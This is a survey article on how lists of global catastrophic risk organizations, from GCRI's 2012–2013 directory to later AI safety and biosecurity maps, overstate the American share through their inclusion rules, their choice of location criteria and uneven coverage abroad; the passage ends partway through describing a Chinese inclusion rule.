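# Where organizations working on global catastrophic risk are located, and how far lists of them overstate the American share

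## What counts as a global catastrophic risk organization

A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is the risk of an event that would seriously damage human well-being worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, and the misuse or failure of new technologies such as artificial intelligence. The most severe are existential risks, which could cause human extinction or a comparable, permanent loss. Think tanks, university groups, government agencies, charities and private donors in many countries work on these risks.

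The United States or a few rich countries dominate every published list of such organizations. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, released the best-known early directory in December 2012. GCRI's announcement, *New Organization Directory Resource*, says that most of the directory's 117 entries were in the United States and that it was probably missing many organizations, especially abroad. How much of the American lead is real depends partly on such gaps, and partly on how compilers decide which organizations qualify and which country each one belongs to.

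### Definitions and thresholds

The term GCR became prominent through *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. According to *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum 2009), they set the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster risk office, describes how later writers raised the threshold. A 2016 report from Sweden's Global Challenges Foundation set it at the loss of 10% of the world's population. In 2022 the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp and his colleagues proposed 25%, plus severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply. Sundaram and Mani consider the 10 million and 10% figures arbitrary, though both are widely used.

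The 2016 threshold of ten percent of the population is about 800 million people today, some eighty times the 2008 figure. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 100 million people, or 5.4% of the population at the time, by the highest estimate that Sundaram and Mani cite. That meets the 2008 threshold but falls well short of the 2016 one, so an agency that prepares for a repeat of 1918 works on GCR under the first definition but arguably not under the second.

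The boundaries of existential risk are similarly unclear. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) includes permanent global collapse and long-lasting global dictatorship alongside extinction. The United States Congress used a narrower definition in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which limits existential risk to outcomes "that would result in human extinction" (quoted in Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*).

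In practice, compilers usually decide whether an organization belongs on a list by using an inclusion rule, often unstated, rather than a number. Barrett, Baum and colleagues (2013) wrote that the organizations in *Organization Directory*, the second version of the GCRI list, "all do some work on GCR" and that many also work on other topics. A rule that loose can admit both a two-person charity and a defense ministry.

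### Dedicated, single-hazard and general organizations

Most lists mix three groups:

- **Dedicated organizations** have GCR or existential risk as a whole as their stated main purpose. GCRI is one. There are not many: Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, wrote that only "a few organizations" focus explicitly on GCR in general, and named GCRI and the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge among them.
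- **Single-hazard organizations** work on one source of GCR. The B612 Foundation works on asteroids, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament on nuclear weapons, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on artificial intelligence.
- **General organizations** are large bodies for which GCR is a small part of the work, such as the Brookings Institution or the US Department of Defense.

Some organizations fit more than one group. Sundaram and Mani file the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* under nuclear security, while Barrett and colleagues describe it as also covering climate change and emerging technologies. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) works on one consequence, the loss of food supply, whatever hazard causes it, so it could reasonably go in either of the first two groups.

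General organizations are the hardest to classify consistently. Sundaram and Mani point out that institutions may not recognize that a problem they are responsible for could reach catastrophic scale. A health ministry or a grain reserve authority might do relevant work for decades without describing it in terms of catastrophic risk. Whether it is listed then depends on whether the compiler happens to know of it, which presumably favors organizations in the compiler's own country.

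A country's total can change a great deal depending on which of the groups are counted. In the appendix to their review, Sundaram and Mani sort university institutes into those "mainly dedicated" to existential and global catastrophic risk and those where existential risk is "a focus of study". None of the four dedicated institutes is American; they are at Cambridge, Oxford, Kyoto and Peking universities. Eleven of the fourteen in the other category are American, including Harvard's Belfer Center and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

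| Inclusion rule for university institutes | American | Total | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly dedicated | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| A focus of study | 11 | 14 | 79% |
| Both | 11 | 18 | 61% |

These numbers are small and cover only universities. Two dedicated American organizations, GCRI and the Future of Life Institute, appear on a separate list of independent institutes, so the American share of dedicated organizations is not zero. The classification of Kyoto and Peking as mainly dedicated is also doubtful. It is hard to reconcile with the text of the same review, where Sundaram and Mani write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on GCR or existential risk. Without Kyoto and Peking, only the two British universities remain in the dedicated category.

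The American share of a list also depends on which hazards it covers. Sundaram and Mani list five organizations under artificial intelligence and nanotechnology, all of them American. They also list five under systemic complexity, the study of how failures spread through connected systems, but only the Santa Fe Institute is American. A compiler who thinks of GCR mainly as a problem of dangerous technologies will therefore find more American organizations than one who thinks of it as a problem of fragile systems.

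### Types of institution

Organizations also differ in who funds them, who directs their work and what they produce. The table gives the typical arrangement for each type.

| Type | Who pays | Who directs the work | What it produces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank | Donors, grants, contracts | Its director and board | Policy reports, briefings | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute |
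| University group | The university and research funders | Academics, under university rules | Papers, books, trained researchers | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |
| Government agency | Taxpayers | Ministers or officials, under law | Rules, stockpiles, warnings, risk assessments | US Federal Emergency Management Agency |
| Private foundation | A donor or an endowment | The donor or trustees | Grants, sometimes reports | Global Challenges Foundation |
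| Intergovernmental body | Member states and other contributors | Member states and a secretariat | Agreements, standards, alerts | World Health Organization |
| Advocacy group | Members and donors | Its officers or board | Campaigns, lobbying | Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament |
| Company | Clients or investors | Owners and managers | Products, paid analysis | Eurasia Group |

Organizations often do the work of more than one type. The Global Challenges Foundation is a funder, but it also publishes a yearly risk report with contributions from international experts, such as *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2023). GCRI is a think tank whose staff publish academic papers, and it describes its role as a bridge between scholarship and professional practice in government and industry. A legislature can also assign GCR work to a government agency. Since the 2022 act, the U.S. Code's *Assessment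 of global catastrophic risk* (2022) has required the Secretary of Homeland Security to help coordinate an assessment of such risks.

Some funders shape the field but count as one organization each, the same as any group they fund. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies on expert panels and on regranting (passing money to others who choose the recipients), recommended grants to 89 organizations in 2025.

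Comparisons between countries depend on which types of organization a list includes. Nearly every country has a public health agency and some kind of disaster authority, while private foundations interested in human extinction are rare. If a compiler lists government agencies at home but only think tanks abroad, the list will exaggerate the home country's lead.

### What "located in" means

An organization can have its headquarters in one country, its legal registration in another, its main funder in a third, and most of its staff in several others. ALLFED shows how widely these can be spread.

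ALLFED is American by address. Its legal entity is a nonprofit corporation in Lafayette, Colorado, although it also has separate entities in the United Kingdom and Australia. The 2025 literature review gives the Colorado address as the affiliation of Jehn and one of the eight co-authors. But ALLFED (2022) described its team as fully remote, and reported that its co-founder David Denkenberger was about to take up a professorship in Christchurch, New Zealand. By 2025 the team, many of them volunteers, spanned 28 countries, according to ALLFED (2025).

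ALLFED received $1,154,000 in 2021 from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund had supplied most of ALLFED's income for years, as ALLFED (2024) acknowledged, and ALLFED had to halve its budget when the fund sharply reduced its support. The funder is therefore a better guide than the Lafayette address to which decisions keep ALLFED going.

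ALLFED adds one to the American total if organizations are counted by headquarters. If they are counted by where staff live, it adds a fraction to each of 28 countries, and if they are counted by where their best-known researcher works, it adds one to New Zealand's total. The difference matters because ALLFED reports that people associated with it are four of the ten most prolific authors in the field. When those authors give only the Colorado address, a count of papers by affiliation will credit the United States with work they may have done elsewhere.

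Legal registration is no more reliable as a guide. GCRI has operated as a project of a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations and handles legal obligations for a smaller group. ALLFED began under a similar arrangement. A search of charity registers could miss such a group or find only its sponsor. GCRI also has no obvious home city. The Future of Life Institute described it in an overview as decentralized, with people mostly in New York, San Francisco and Washington. All three cities are in the United States, so this does not affect a count by country.

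An intergovernmental body's headquarters is easy to find, but its location reveals little about which country to credit for the work. The World Health Organization is based in Geneva, but it would be odd to count its pandemic work as Swiss.

No rule for assigning organizations to countries is perfect, but headquarters are the most practical basis for comparison because nearly every list and website gives them. Below, "host country" means the country where an organization has its headquarters, unless the text specifies registration, staff or funding. This choice biases the comparison toward countries where it is convenient to incorporate a charity or raise money for one.

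### When the organizations appeared

Organized work on threats to humanity as a whole goes back to the atomic bomb. In 1945 scientists from the American bomb project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which since 1947 has run the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself. The Federation of American Scientists also dates from 1945. Jehn and colleagues mention two British groups, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Committee of 100, which organized mass demonstrations against nuclear weapons. These were single-hazard organizations as defined above, though some later broadened their scope.

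Dedicated organizations came much later, after Bostrom had introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. The main foundings followed within about a decade:

- **2005:** the Future of Humanity Institute, at the University of Oxford (since closed).
- **2011:** the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in the United States. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis.
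- **2011 or 2012:** the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at the University of Cambridge.
- **2012:** the Global Challenges Foundation, in Sweden.
- **2014:** the Future of Life Institute, in the United States.

Accounts differ on when the Cambridge centre was founded, probably because people mean different things by founding. Sundaram and Mani, who work at the centre, give 2011, while others give 2012. In July 2013, Barrett and colleagues still listed a "Cambridge Project for Existential Risk", which aimed to establish a research centre at the university. A project can have founders and a name well before it has staff or an office, so a compiler has to decide when to start counting it.

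Of these five early dedicated organizations, two are American, two are British and one is Swedish. The much larger American share of the directories must therefore come mostly from the single-hazard and general organizations that the compilers chose to include.

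## The 2013 directory counted by country and by type of institution

GCRI published its directory in December 2012 and updated it in July 2013, but did not break it down by country. Of the 130 entries in the 2013 version, 97 (75%) have their headquarters in the United States. Only about half a dozen of the 130 are organizations dedicated to global catastrophic risk. More than a quarter of the American entries are federal agencies, programs, laboratories and institutes, and GCRI listed hardly any comparable government bodies from other countries.

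### How GCRI built the directory

According to GCRI's launch post, Tim Maher compiled the directory by combining several earlier lists, removing unrelated organizations and writing a short annotation for each entry. Maher was a research assistant at GCRI for nine months during a master's program at Bard College, according to a newsletter reprinted beside GCRI's *Baum To Moderate Megadisasters Panel At AGU Science Policy Conference*. Three GCRI colleagues and four outside contributors also worked on the directory. GCRI did not name the earlier lists, but any national slant in them would have carried over into the directory.

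A December 2012 notice, on the same blog page as GCRI's *Happy Apocalypse Day* (2012), presents the directory as part of an effort to map the talent available for work on GCR. Seven months later, in GCRI's *Organization Directory Updates*, Seth Baum reported that people had used the directory for job searches and networking. He also called it "Exhibit A" against the belief that GCR is a fringe topic. A long list that includes the Department of Defense is useful for countering that belief, but it is a poor guide to how many organizations treat GCR as their main concern.

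Baum's post gives a total of 130 organizations and the directory page gives 131, but the page lists only 130. Baum named 15 additions to the original 117, which would make 132, so GCRI must also have removed at least two.

GCRI knew its list had gaps abroad, and in 2012 it asked readers to point out organizations it had missed. The 2013 page repeated the request, and Barrett and colleagues added that they "would especially welcome organizations based outside the United States". Ten of the 15 additions were still American. Four were foreign: the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain, the X Center in Vienna, and two in Sydney, one of which is a joint project of the other. The American share was 67% among the additions and 76% among the entries carried over, but this difference is small and based on few organizations.

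### The count

The table assigns each entry to the country where it had its headquarters in 2013. Programs and laboratories are assigned to the country of the body that runs them, so the World Health Organization's outbreak alert system counts as Swiss. Where the annotation gives no location, the table uses the organization's generally known address. Eight entries have no single host country and remain unassigned.

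The government row covers agencies, their programs and laboratories, and institutes that a national government set up. The think tank row also includes independent nonprofits that run their own projects, such as the B612 Foundation.

| Type | United States | Britain | Switzerland | Other countries | Unassigned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 27 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| Think tank or independent institute | 40 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 50 |
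| University group | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Foundation | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Association, network or advocacy group | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 18 |
| Company | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| International program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **97** | **6** | **5** | **14** | **8** | **130** |

Of the 14 entries in other countries, three are in Austria, two each in Australia and Germany, and one each in Canada, China, France, India, Italy, Norway and Sweden. None has its headquarters in Africa, Latin America, Russia or Japan. The Council of the Americas works on Latin America but is based in New York.

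Even these figures overstate how well the directory covers other countries. Eleven of the 25 entries with a foreign host are international bodies that happen to have an office there, such as the World Economic Forum's risk network and the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank project. A compiler in any country would probably know of these bodies. Only the other 14 are national or local organizations that a compiler has to look for country by country, and six of those are British.

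The choice of hazards also favored the United States. Ten entries cover only nanotechnology, which was a more prominent worry in 2013 than it is now, and eight of them are American. They include separate projects at Harvard, Yale, the Illinois Institute of Technology and California Polytechnic. GCRI did not list the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose secretariat is in Geneva, or the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany.

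GCRI knew of activity in Africa and South America, where it listed no organizations. Its *New Conferences Directory Resource*, from the following spring, covers 66 conferences on every continent except Antarctica. This is only weak evidence of missing organizations, since a body in Geneva or New York can hold a conference in Nairobi, but it suggests that GCRI could find events abroad more easily than institutions.

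### Entries without a clear host country

The eight unassigned entries are mostly networks:

- **British American Security Information Council:** a think tank with offices in London and Washington.
- **Pugwash Conferences:** a scientists' disarmament movement with offices in Rome, London, Geneva and Washington.
- **Reaching Critical Will:** a disarmament program run from New York by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which has its headquarters in Geneva.
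- **International Committee for Robot Arms Control:** four academics declared its founding in Sheffield, England, according to ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009). The leaders on ICRAC's membership page work at universities in New York, Britain and Germany.
- **Middle East Consortium on Infectious Disease Surveillance:** a joint Israeli, Jordanian and Palestinian body.
- **International Group of Funding Agencies for Global Change Research:** a forum of national research funders.
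- **Resilience Alliance:** a research network with members on several continents.
- **Molecular Nanotechnology Lab:** the annotation gives no university or country. The University of Alicante in Spain has a laboratory of this name.

Counting all eight unclear cases as American would raise the American share from 75% to 81% (105 of 130), so they make little difference to the result.

Some of the entries assigned to one country could also be assigned to another. Connecting Organizations for Regional Disease Surveillance (CORDS) counts as French because it registered in Lyon in 2012. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that is also in the directory, served as its interim secretariat, and CORDS names several American foundations among its early supporters. *Creating a Global Dialogue on Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Gresham, Smolinski and colleagues, 2013), the network's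 own account of its purpose, has authors at American and Thai institutions and none in France.

CORDS also shows how the directory missed work in poorer countries. The leaders of six regional surveillance networks founded CORDS, but GCRI listed only one of the six, the Middle Eastern consortium. It left out the networks for the Mekong basin, East Africa and southern Africa, although anyone who looked up the members of CORDS would have found them.

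### American agencies and their missing counterparts

The 27 American government entries range from whole departments to single grant programs. They include the Department of Defense, the Marine Corps unit that responds to chemical and biological incidents, and a National Science Foundation program that funds research on decision making.

Thirteen of the 27 entries are part of another entry. GCRI listed the Department of Defense and five of its parts, the Department of Homeland Security and two of its parts, the intelligence community and two of its parts, and the National Nuclear Security Administration and two of its laboratories. It also listed the State Department's Office of Cooperative Threat Reduction and that office's biosecurity program.

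The remaining pair comes from the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), the former foreign aid agency. One entry is its Emerging Pandemic Threats program, and the other is PREVENT, which tried to change the practices that let animal diseases reach people. USAID described PREVENT as one of the program's four projects. FHI 360 (2023), the nonprofit that ran PREVENT for USAID, notes that Australia's aid agency also paid for some of the work in Southeast Asia from 2012.

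GCRI listed three national government bodies outside the United States: the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, India's Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, and the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway. The Indian institute is a state-funded think tank, much like two of the American entries, the US Institute of Peace and the Wilson Center. Excluding the Indian institute and those two American entries leaves 25 American government bodies and 2 from other countries.

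Other governments plainly had bodies that did similar work in 2013. The table gives some of them, none of which is in the directory.

| American entry | Britain | France | Germany | Japan | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Public Health England | Institut de veille sanitaire | Robert Koch Institute | National Institute of Infectious Diseases | Rospotrebnadzor |
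| Federal Emergency Management Agency | Civil Contingencies Secretariat | General Directorate for Civil Security and Crisis Management | Federal Office of Civil Protection and Disaster Assistance | Fire and Disaster Management Agency | EMERCOM |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Atomic Weapons Establishment | Military division of the Atomic Energy Commission | No nuclear weapons | No nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov |

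These gaps probably arose because the compilers knew the American government better than foreign ones. They worked mostly in New York, San Francisco and Washington, and knew the federal government well enough to pick out individual programs, but they seem to have come across foreign agencies only occasionally. The inclusion rule cannot explain the gaps, because GCRI asked only that an organization do some work on GCR, and if the Chinese disease control center qualified, so did the Robert Koch Institute. Language cannot be the whole explanation either, because British agencies publish in English and GCRI listed none of them.

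American agencies arguably matter more to the rest of the world than most of their counterparts do, at least in disease surveillance. By 2024 the United States had formal health security partnerships with more than 50 countries, according to *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025), a regularly updated fact sheet from KFF, an American health policy organization. This could justify some of the directory's emphasis on American agencies, but not listing a Marine Corps response unit while leaving out every European public health agency.

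The table below shows how much the missing governments change the American share. Its first three rows rearrange or remove existing entries, and the last two add foreign ones.

| Change to the directory | American | Total | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold each part into its parent entry | 84 | 116 | 72% |
| Remove all government bodies | 70 | 100 | 70% |
| Keep only think tanks and independent institutes | 40 | 50 | 80% |
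| Add the 13 bodies in the table above and the five countries' defense ministries | 97 | 148 | 66% |
| Add 27 government bodies for each of the five countries | 97 | 265 | 37% |

The last row is an extreme case, since few governments have as many separate agencies as the American one. It shows how much the total depends on how thoroughly a compiler lists foreign government agencies. Removing governments entirely, however, lowers the American share by only five percentage points. Most of the American lead in this directory comes from private organizations, particularly think tanks.

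The same familiarity may have shaped the choice of think tanks. The annotations for at least seven private American entries describe their purpose in terms of the United States' own security, welfare or foreign policy. These entries include the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the Center for the National Interest and the Committee on the Present Danger. GCRI left out the International Institute for Strategic Studies and Chatham House in London, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and the German Institute for International and Security Affairs in Berlin, all of which had published on nuclear weapons for decades. The eight foundations listed are all American. GCRI omitted the Wellcome Trust in London, which was already one of the world's largest private funders of research on infectious disease.

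GCRI also missed important American organizations. The directory has no entry for NASA, which ran the main search for dangerous asteroids, or for the RAND Corporation or the Gates Foundation. The Union of Concerned Scientists is also missing, though the Future of Life Institute included it in an overview of organizations in the field. Measuring how much worse the foreign coverage was therefore requires an estimate of how many eligible organizations each country had, not just a list of missing foreign ones.

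### What became of the listed organizations

All of the directory's links worked in July 2013. A later list, *The map of x-risk-preventing organizations, people and internet resources*, reports that many of them had already stopped working.

A dead link does not always mean an organization has closed. The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk became the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The UPMC Center for Health Security moved to Johns Hopkins University, and CORDS now refers to the Skoll Global Threats Fund as Ending Pandemics.

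At least five of the 25 entries with a foreign host have since closed. The International Human Dimensions Programme in Bonn ended in 2014, the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme in Stockholm in 2015, the Oxford Research Group in 2020, and both the Future of Humanity Institute and Switzerland's Blue Brain Project in 2024. The EastWest Institute in New York closed in 2021, and some of the smaller American nonprofits have probably closed too, so these cases do not show that foreign organizations were less likely to last.

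The largest changes on the American side came in 2025, when the Trump administration dismantled or sharply reduced several federally funded institutions, including three that are relevant to the directory.

USAID told its staff in March 2025 that most would lose their jobs by 1 July and the rest by 2 September, according to the Congressional Research Service. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the agency would stop providing foreign assistance on 1 July (Kekatos and Boccia, 2025, *USAID programs now being run by State Department as agency ends operations*). The State Department took over the remaining health programs.

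Some of the pandemic work that GCRI had listed had already ended by then. PREDICT, the best-known part of the Emerging Pandemic Threats program, searched for unknown animal viruses that might infect people. It ended after ten years of funding, according to Makowski's *Zoonotic Disease Research Program Shut Down*. USAID's *PREDICT Emerging Pandemic Threats Project* (2025) dates the end of PREDICT's second phase to September 2020, more than four years before the cuts.

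The 2025 cuts affected its successors. USAID had about 50 people supporting the response to outbreaks abroad, and KFF reports that the number fell to six within weeks. Funding fell less sharply. Congress appropriated $1.1 billion for health security work with individual countries in fiscal year 2026, down from $1.25 billion in 2024, though the administration has canceled or suspended some projects. American decisions also affected the World Health Organization, which counts as a Swiss entry. The United States halted its funding and then completed its withdrawal in January 2026.

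Congress created the US Institute of Peace, a think tank, in the 1980s to help prevent and end conflicts. The Trump administration removed its board and seized its headquarters in March 2025. A federal judge ruled the takeover unlawful in May, but an appeals court suspended that ruling while the government appealed. By December the administration had fired the staff twice and put the president's name on the building (Price and Fields, 2025, *Trump added his name to the U.S. Institute of Peace building*).

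The appeals court paused the case in September 2025 until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute about the Federal Trade Commission. This chronology comes from Just Security's *If the U.S. Wants Durable Peace, It Must Protect the Institutions* (2026), an article by the institute's ousted acting president, a plaintiff who expected to win. The Supreme Court has since found that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. That ruling weakens the institute's position but may not settle its case, because its lawyers argue that the institute is entirely outside the president's executive authority.

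The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank that Congress chartered in 1968, survives in a much smaller form. An executive order in March 2025 cut it to the minimum the law requires. Nearly all of its roughly 130 employees went on leave in April, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk's task force shuts down DC think tank Wilson Center*. High North News' *Research Institute Wilson Center Shuts Down After Executive Order* reported that five people would remain: a president, two federal employees and two research fellows. Both headlines overstate the outcome, since *Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze* (Bravender, 2025) reported that in September 2025 the center still had a president and was planning its future.

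A count by headquarters barely registers any of this. The Wilson Center is one American organization with 130 employees and still one with five.

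## Later lists, and how to measure what a list misses

The United States still has more entries than any other country on the main lists since 2013, but its share ranges from 39% to 70%. Differences in inclusion rules explain much of this range. Uneven coverage is harder to detect because compilers rarely know how many eligible organizations they have missed. They probably miss a larger proportion abroad. If a list includes 80% of eligible American organizations but only 30% of foreign ones, and 76% of its entries are American, the true American share is about 55%.

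### How compilers find organizations

In *The map of x-risk-preventing organizations, people and internet resources*, Alexei Turchin names three earlier attempts to map the field: GCRI's directory, a 2014 list by S. Armstrong, and a map by Andrew Critch. He objected that Critch had ignored organizations with a different view of the nature of global risks. Turchin tried to include every active organization that aims to prevent such risks, and counted some individuals as organizations if they had an important blog or field of research. He used only public sources.

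Another compiler could not easily repeat this, because it depends on judging what an organization values. Turchin also noticed that small organizations tended to ignore one another and mostly tried to work with large ones, particularly the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. A compiler who starts with the large organizations and follows their contacts will therefore tend to find groups with American or British connections first.

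The 2014 list has 19 entries and is limited to organizations that work on more than one global risk. Its compiler relied on his own knowledge, web searches and links from related sites. The only Asian entry, India's Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, is also one of only two organizations headquartered in Asia in GCRI's 2013 directory. Two compilers are unlikely to have picked this institute independently out of all those in Asia, so the 2014 compiler may have drawn on GCRI's directory.

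A researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities later compiled a larger database, with more than 130 entries. He worked quickly and partly from memory. He tried to cover all the relevant organizations within effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Outside the movement, he included only some of the organizations he knew, though he thought at least hundreds could qualify. He later collected possible additions, including groups in Norway, Denmark, France and Australia.

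Several recent lists cover a single hazard. Görlitz, Grimm and colleagues (2023) started their *Map of the biosecurity landscape* because they wanted a biosecurity equivalent of an existing map of AI safety organizations. They first looked for organizations that explicitly worked on global catastrophic biological risks, then expanded the map to biosecurity in general. According to *map of ai safety v2*, a later redesign of the AI map divides organizations, programs and projects into 16 categories.

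Stephen McAleese counted organizations and staff in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and 500 on related policy, governance and advocacy. He thanked Ryan Kidd of MATS, an American program that trains AI safety researchers, for sharing data on organizations.

MATS then commissioned a census of its own. According to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), a contractor spent several weeks in spring 2026 trying to find every AI safety organization and to estimate its staff and spending, almost entirely from public information. The contractor left the results for MATS to publish later in the year, but described several problems that affect any such count:

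- **People with several posts:** one person appeared in a senior position at four organizations. He and others like him had funded many of the groups they helped to lead or advise.
- **Organizations that support others:** the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research expenses for 26 groups and helps a large funder administer grants. Some of the projects it supports have nothing to do with AI.
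- **Partial focus:** Non-Trivial, a program for young researchers, devotes an estimated 10–25% of its funding and effort to people working on AI risk.
- **Inactive websites:** many sites have a statement about the importance of AI safety and an email address, but no sign of any work. At least one apparently inactive group may be working quietly.

If an organization's website is inactive, a compiler can more easily find out whether anyone still works there when it is in the compiler's own country, because a colleague may know. The compiler has to guess about organizations abroad, and may well leave them out.

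### How the inclusion rule changes the American share

One section of the World Academy of Art and Science's directory *Existential Threats and Risks to All* uses an unusual rule for inclusion. It lists 23 providers of global risk overviews, meaning organizations that publish broad reports or surveys about risk. The table compares this list with the others and locates each organization by its headquarters, using generally known addresses where the compilers gave none.

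| List | What qualifies an organization | Entries | American | American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCRI, 2013 | Some work on GCR | 130 | 97 | 75% |
| 2014 list | Work on several global risks | 19 | 12 | 63% |
| Görlitz and colleagues, think tanks only | Work on biosecurity | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| McAleese, technical | Research on AI safety | 69 | At least 41 | At least 59% |
| McAleese, non-technical | AI policy, governance or advocacy | 45 | At least 22 | At least 49% |
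| Sundaram and Mani, appendix | Work related to existential or catastrophic risk | 51 | 25 | 49% |
| World Academy of Art and Science | Publishing overviews of global risk | 23 | 9 | 39% |

The figures for AI safety are minimums because 12 technical and four non-technical groups have no clear headquarters. If all of these were American, the American share would be 77% for technical groups and 58% for non-technical groups.

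The World Academy total would be ten if it included the United Nations Development Programme, which has its headquarters in New York. France and Britain have three entries each, the Netherlands and Switzerland two each, and Belgium, Germany and Sweden one each. Gallup, an American polling company, and Britain's Lloyd's Register Foundation have separate entries, although they produce the same survey, the World Risk Poll.

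The low American share comes largely from the kind of organization on the list. Eleven of the 23 are companies, including the insurers AXA and Swiss Re and the accounting firms BDO and KPMG. GCRI listed only four companies among 130 organizations. Large insurers and accounting firms have headquarters in many European cities, so including them makes a list look more European.

A later list will not necessarily look more global than an earlier one. Every organization on the World Academy list has its headquarters in the United States or Europe, whereas GCRI's directory at least had entries in China and India. Few organizations can afford to survey the whole world every year, and most of those that can are in rich countries. The American share is a poor measure of how well a list covers the rest of the world, because a compiler can lower it considerably just by adding organizations in London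 and Paris.

Sundaram and Mani compiled their appendix at the University of Cambridge, and about half of its entries are American. The American share is higher among university institutes (11 of 18) than among independent institutes and think tanks (5 of 15).

The appendix also omits organizations that its compilers know well. Sundaram and Mani prepared their review in collaboration with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva, but the appendix doesn't list it. It also leaves out the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, which published one of the reports they cite. Since these British researchers missed a Swiss partner and a London think tank, they have probably also missed many organizations in countries they know less well.

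The appendix also lists institutes at Kyoto and Peking universities as mainly dedicated, which conflicts with the statement in the main text that Asia and Africa have none. The appendix includes the African Centre for Disaster Studies too, but that doesn't conflict with the text, since a center can study disasters without focusing on global ones. Sundaram and Mani probably counted only institutions that used the terms themselves in the main text, but accepted a name like "Human Survivability" in the appendix. Under this looser rule, Asia has as many dedicated university institutes as Britain.

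The biosecurity map has a similar problem, because its headings make American organizations appear to be absent. Görlitz and colleagues list seven think tanks as explicitly focused on catastrophic or existential risks from pandemics, all under the heading for Europe, though one is in Israel. They did not use this category for American think tanks. They put 16 of those under a broader heading, "Explicitly focused on biosecurity", including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whose researchers had published a working definition of global catastrophic biological risks in 2017.

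The map's coverage of governments is also uneven. Görlitz and colleagues list nine American government bodies as main entries, some with their own subdivisions. For Europe they name two European Union bodies and several German ones, and cover all other national governments in a single line about ministries and stockpiling authorities. They presumably knew the German government better than its neighbors. The map has no heading for Asia, Africa or Latin America, and it lists Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works mostly on Latin America, among the international bodies.

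Counting staff instead of organizations can change the American share too. About 49% of the non-technical organizations on McAleese's list are American, but they account for only about 40% of the staff. The main reason is the European AI Office in Brussels, which has an estimated 50 people working on AI safety but counts as one organization, the same as an American watchdog with one person. For technical research, the American share is about 60% by either measure.

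These staff numbers are rough. A commenter from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work, and McAleese agreed that he may have overestimated in some cases. He also listed ten full-time staff for the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describe as a network of existing institutions with no staff and almost no budget.

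### Testing a list against a Chinese one

China is a good place to check the coverage of the AI safety lists, because a Chinese organization regularly publishes a count of the country's research groups. McAleese's technical list contains only one group in China, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, but about 15 American university groups and researchers, including two at New York University.

A researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley objected that "many Chinese groups in particular are notably missing", including some that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. He suggested searching Chinese research institutes and asked how McAleese had found the organizations and estimated their staff numbers.

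McAleese replied that he had found organizations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He then visited their websites to estimate how many people worked there. He acknowledged that he might have missed some organizations and asked for suggestions. He therefore did not copy staff numbers from the AI tool without checking them, but visiting websites could not reveal organizations that his searches had missed. Searches in English would find few research groups whose web pages are mainly in Chinese.

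As Ng explains in *AI Policy in China*, Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise that focuses on AI safety and governance. Its researchers can read Chinese sources and know the country's universities, so they are much less likely to miss a Chinese group. They also set out their inclusion rule precisely in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024):

1. They collected papers on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models, plus some specialized scientific ones) from April 2023 to May 2024, provided that Chinese authors had contributed substantially.
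2. They noted the last two or three authors of each paper, who usually guide the research.
3. They listed a group if at least one of its researchers was in that position on three or more papers.

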